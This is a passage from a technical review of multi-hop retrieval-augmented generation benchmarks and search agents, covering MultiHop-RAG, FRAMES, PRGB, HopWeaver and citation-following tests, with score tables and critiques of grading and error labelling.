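The first column includes MultiHop-RAG's 301 unanswerable questions and the second doesn't. GPT-4 usually recognized that these had no answer. If it got all of them right, its accuracy with retrieved chunks was only about 50% on the answerable questions, and gold evidence raised it by 39 points instead of 33.

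The gold evidence made little difference for the weaker models, which may partly reflect poor reasoning. Tang and Yang found that Mixtral made reasoning errors, often misreading negations and confusing the order of events. Llama 2's score of 32% is low enough to suggest another cause. Nearly two thirds of the answerable questions are comparison or temporal questions, which usually have two possible answers, so guessing on those would score 32% overall even if every other answer were wrong. The model may have declined often or given answers in a form that the grader didn't accept.

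Newer models haven't clearly passed GPT-4's 89% on MultiHop-RAG. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest score with all the evidence provided was an F1 of 84.4. The two scores use different measures, but faulty questions or answer keys may now limit scores on this benchmark more than the models' reasoning does.

FRAMES requires more calculation. Krishna and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 73% of the questions correctly when given all the gold articles. About 80% of its errors were on questions that required arithmetic, reading a table, or a final step such as converting a year to Roman numerals. In 2026, Tao and colleagues found about 98% accuracy on 81 selected questions, so these weaknesses have largely disappeared if those questions are representative.

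Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, try to measure how well a generator uses documents when it can't answer from memory. They collected 16,033 facts about people, events and other subjects and had language models write documents around them. Each document has a placeholder where the key fact belongs. During the test, a program fills the placeholder with different values, such as a series of dates, and the expected answer changes to match. In the main experiment, each model answers every question three times, with a different value each time, and the scores are averaged.

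The questions test three abilities. Filtering means finding one fact among irrelevant documents, some of which concern closely related things. Combination means collecting several facts, such as all the host cities of an event. Reasoning means drawing a conclusion that no document states. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 85% | 76% |
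| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 66% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking first | 91% | 78% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B, answering directly | 84% | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking first | 88% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 83% | 59% | 62% |

Of the three abilities tested, combination improved most when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking on beat the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with it off on all three. Models that answered directly tended to pick a misleading answer or leave something out. For example, GPT-4o gave one shape for eucalyptus leaves when the documents gave two.

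The filtering scores partly depend on how answers are graded. The main measure is whether the expected words appear in the answer, so a small model that copies a phrase can score higher than a larger one that rewords it. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models often gave only the month and year when the document also gave the day. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user needs.

Placeholders also keep a model from answering correctly from memory, but its memory can still mislead it. One question asks when Mozart performed the "Turkish March". The correct document gives a date in 1786, while a distractor says that Bobby McFerrin, a modern singer, performed it in 1783. GPT-4o answered with the 1783 date. Music historians usually date the piece to around 1783, so the model's memory may have made the wrong date seem more plausible. The distractor is also absurd, because the program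 filled in a date without regard to when McFerrin lived.

The reasoning questions also depend on more than the documents. One asks how much it costs to borrow books from Harvard, and the document gives the fees for Ivy League schools, so the model must supply the fact that Harvard is one of them. Low scores on such questions could come from missing knowledge, weak reasoning or reasonable caution about applying a general rule to one library.

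A correct answer can also include unsupported statements. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) split answers from two small models into claims and had the same models check each claim against the retrieved text. Before filtering, every claim was supported in only 56–76% of the answers. Filtering out doubtful claims raised this to 96–97%, but it left 49–90% of the answers empty, and empty answers counted as fully supported.

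### One search or several

FRAMES also provides an early comparison of single and repeated searches. Krishna and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the same BM25 search of Wikipedia throughout:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 41% |
| One search, two articles | 45% |
| One search, four articles | 47% |
| Five rounds of searches, with advice on planning | 66% |
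| All the gold articles | 73% |

A single search found only 12% of the gold articles when it returned two results, and 15% when it returned four. With repeated searching, the model wrote five queries per round and could read the results before the next round. This closed nearly four fifths of the performance gap between having no documents and having all the right ones.

Some of this gain comes from retrieving more articles, rather than from using what one round finds in the next. Five rounds of five queries, with ten articles per query, can return up to 250 articles, compared with four in the single search. A fairer comparison would give a single round of searches the same number of articles. But more articles alone weren't enough. Accuracy reached only about 52% over five rounds with two articles per query, or up to 50 articles in total, and no advice on planning.

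Krishna and colleagues found that the model often got stuck. In one test, it had to find the middle name of the US president who died on the same day of the year as Virginia Woolf. The model found that Woolf died on March 28, but six of its eleven queries were about Franklin D. Roosevelt, who died on April 12. When the instructions included examples of good searches and told the model not to repeat itself, it found the right president, Dwight Eisenhower. The retriever was the same in both cases, so the model's choice of queries caused the failure.

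*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that repeated retrieval on scientific multi-hop questions can exceed the accuracy models reach with the gold evidence, which researchers often treat as the upper limit for better retrieval. One possible reason is that long inputs distract the model. Accuracy did generally fall as the gold evidence got longer, but many of the questions that only repeated retrieval got right had fairly short evidence, between 150 and 800 tokens. The study suggests that models do better when they receive evidence in stages and can record partial answers as they go. Repeated retrieval also gave the model more room to write, which may have helped in the same way that thinking first helped on the placeholder test. Incomplete gold evidence could produce the same result, because a search might find a missing fact.

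### Methods that fail to transfer

If repeated retrieval helps, a method that uses it should beat standard RAG on any multi-hop test. Shen and colleagues found otherwise when they compared five methods on HopWeaver's questions. The table gives F1 out of 100:

| Method | How it works | HopWeaver, bridge | HopWeaver, comparison | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | Searches once | 31.8 | 41.7 | 35.3 | 21.0 |
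| REPLUG | Reads each document separately and averages the predictions | 22.6 | 48.3 | 31.2 | 21.1 |
| SuRe | Summarizes the support for each candidate answer and picks the best | 32.8 | 26.5 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| FLARE | Searches again when the model is unsure of its next sentence | 13.6 | 30.3 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| IRCoT | Uses each new sentence of reasoning as the next query | 15.8 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 32.4 |

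IRCoT scored 18% higher than standard RAG on HotpotQA and 54% higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 50% lower on HopWeaver's bridge questions. Shen and colleagues conclude that advanced methods may depend on the reasoning patterns in the older tests. They present the drop as direct evidence that tests need more varied questions.

That explanation is possible, but the scores being compared also differ in several other ways. HopWeaver ran the methods on its own questions but took the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA scores from the published results of FlashRAG, a toolkit for RAG research. Any difference in the documents, prompts or software would look like a difference between the questions.

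Document length could matter a great deal. HopWeaver's collection has whole Wikipedia articles of up to 4,096 words, but the generator, Llama 3 8B, could receive only 2,048 tokens. If the methods searched whole articles, a single long one could fill the input, and the program would have to cut the rest. This would probably harm IRCoT's performance more than standard RAG's, because IRCoT adds documents in every round.

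The scores on comparison questions also suggest a problem with the setup. These questions don't require a system to find a bridge entity, and a random guess should be right about half the time. Yet all five methods scored below 50. Qwen3-8B, another small model, reached an F1 of 55 on 100 comparison questions with no documents. Weak multi-hop retrieval can't easily explain why systems with documents did worse. They may have declined to answer, lost part of the input, or written long answers that were marked down for extra words. IRCoT and FLARE may be especially prone to writing long answers, because both have the model write sentences before it gives an answer.

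IRCoT also depends on the model's ability to reason. If Llama 3 8B writes a wrong sentence, IRCoT uses it as the next query, and the search moves further from the evidence. IRCoT's prompt normally includes worked examples, which help more when they resemble the test questions. Examples that resemble questions from the older tests would overfit IRCoT to those tests, but better examples might fix this without changing the method.

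The results show that a ranking of methods on one test can be wrong for another. This was already true of the two older sets, where FLARE scored 61% higher than standard RAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA but 21% lower on HotpotQA. Testing whether HopWeaver's questions are the cause would require running all five methods on all the questions with the same documents, a longer input and a stronger model.

### Agents that search repeatedly

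Tang and colleagues distinguish methods such as IRCoT, where a designer fixes the search loop in advance, from agents, which control their own searches. An agent can recover from a bad search, but it can also drop part of the question or stop too soon.

In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate evidence that a retriever can't reach from evidence that an agent never searches for. One of their example questions is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass, but an agent might settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The question is faulty, because Douglass was married to his first wife, Anna Murray, when he published the newspaper, and she is an equally good answer.

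To keep the agent on course, Wei and colleagues gave it a list of sub-questions. The agent marks each one as open or resolved and records the supporting passages. It can answer only when none is open or when it runs out of searches. The retriever and the language model, GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same, so any additional evidence must have been within reach all along. They compared this with an ordinary agent on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and gave each wrong answer one cause. The figures marked "about" come from rounded percentages:

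| Cause of the wrong answer | Ordinary agent | Agent with a list |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Wrong reasoning, or a sub-question resolved too early | about 50 | about 139 |
| The agent gave up | about 39 | about 69 |
| The answer contained the key, but the judge rejected it | about 80 | about 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

The number of answers with missing evidence fell by 148, but the total fell by only 18. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main problem has shifted from finding evidence to checking whether it is sufficient. Some of this shift comes from how they labeled errors. If the agent with a list resolved a sub-question before finding the necessary passage, they counted this as a reasoning error. The ordinary agent keeps no list, so they would usually count the same mistake as missing evidence. If all of the roughly 139 answers in the second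 row lacked a passage, the fall in missing evidence would be about 9 instead of 148. The real figure is probably between the two.

The accuracy figures also conflict. If 533 answers were wrong, the agent with a list got 46.7% right, but Wei and colleagues report 50.2%, up from 44.9% for the ordinary agent. With a different embedding model, the list improved accuracy by only half a percentage point on MuSiQue but by 13 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. About one in six of the wrong answers contained the expected words, so the judge may have marked some of them wrong by mistake.

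Agents can also have the evidence and not read it. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested agents whose searches return short excerpts. The agent has to use a separate tool to read a full passage. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 mini often answered from the excerpts alone. They then added a rule that rejects any answer until the agent has read at least one passage:

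| 1,000 questions from | Answered without reading | Accuracy on those questions | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58% | 73% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42% | 62% |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 23% | 37% |

The rule requiring the agent to call the reading tool raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points across all the questions. The retriever and the model's ability to combine facts had not changed, so the fault was in the agent's procedure. Giving the agent the same text without requiring the call produced less than half of the improvement, so the call itself may have helped. On MuSiQue, most answers were still wrong after the agent had read something, partly because one passage is rarely enough for those questions.

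These experiments used small models. Park and colleagues tested 19, including several that were among the strongest in early 2026, on questions about computer science papers. Each agent started from one paper and had to follow citations to find the one or two gold papers. The table gives the share of questions for which it read part of every gold paper. The expected figure is the square of the one-paper rate, as if the agent had to succeed twice independently:

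| Model | One gold paper | Two gold papers | Expected for two | Correct after reading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 75% | 75% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 78% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 64% | 65% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 60% | 64% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 52% | 39% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 67% | 55% | 44% | 47% |

All 19 models were less likely to find two papers than one. For the four strongest in the table, the drop is about what two separate searches would produce, so there is no sign that multi-hop questions are harder for any reason other than having more to find. The models differ more in what they do with the evidence. Gemma did as well as Claude Opus once it had read both papers, but it found them much less often. MiniMax found them slightly more often than Gemma but then answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A developer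 would need a better searcher for Gemma and a better reader for MiniMax.

The agents also stopped for different reasons. When GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 failed to find both papers, they had often submitted an answer too early. Gemini 3 Flash tended to keep searching and ran out of tokens in 28% of its runs. The test's limits caused some of these failures. Each agent had 30 points and reading a section used 5, so it could read at most six sections even if it used no points on searching. A larger budget might help agents that search too much, but probably not those that stop early.

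Knowing when to stop is even harder when a question has no answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests whether search agents decline multi-hop questions of this kind, and the best of ten frontier models scored only 42.9%. By contrast, the best agents now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions, all of which are supposed to have an answer.

A system can also score high without finding all the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of Park and colleagues' questions correctly, although it had read every gold paper for only 82% of the questions. By their figures, it answered about 106 of the other 185 correctly. That is 57%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. It may have remembered the papers, found the same facts elsewhere, or ruled out weak options. Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 34% right when it hadn't read every gold paper. Claude Opus found all the gold papers slightly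 more often than Gemini, so Gemini's 12-point lead in overall accuracy doesn't come from finding more of the evidence. The gap could be smaller on a company's private files, where memory and multiple-choice options can't help.
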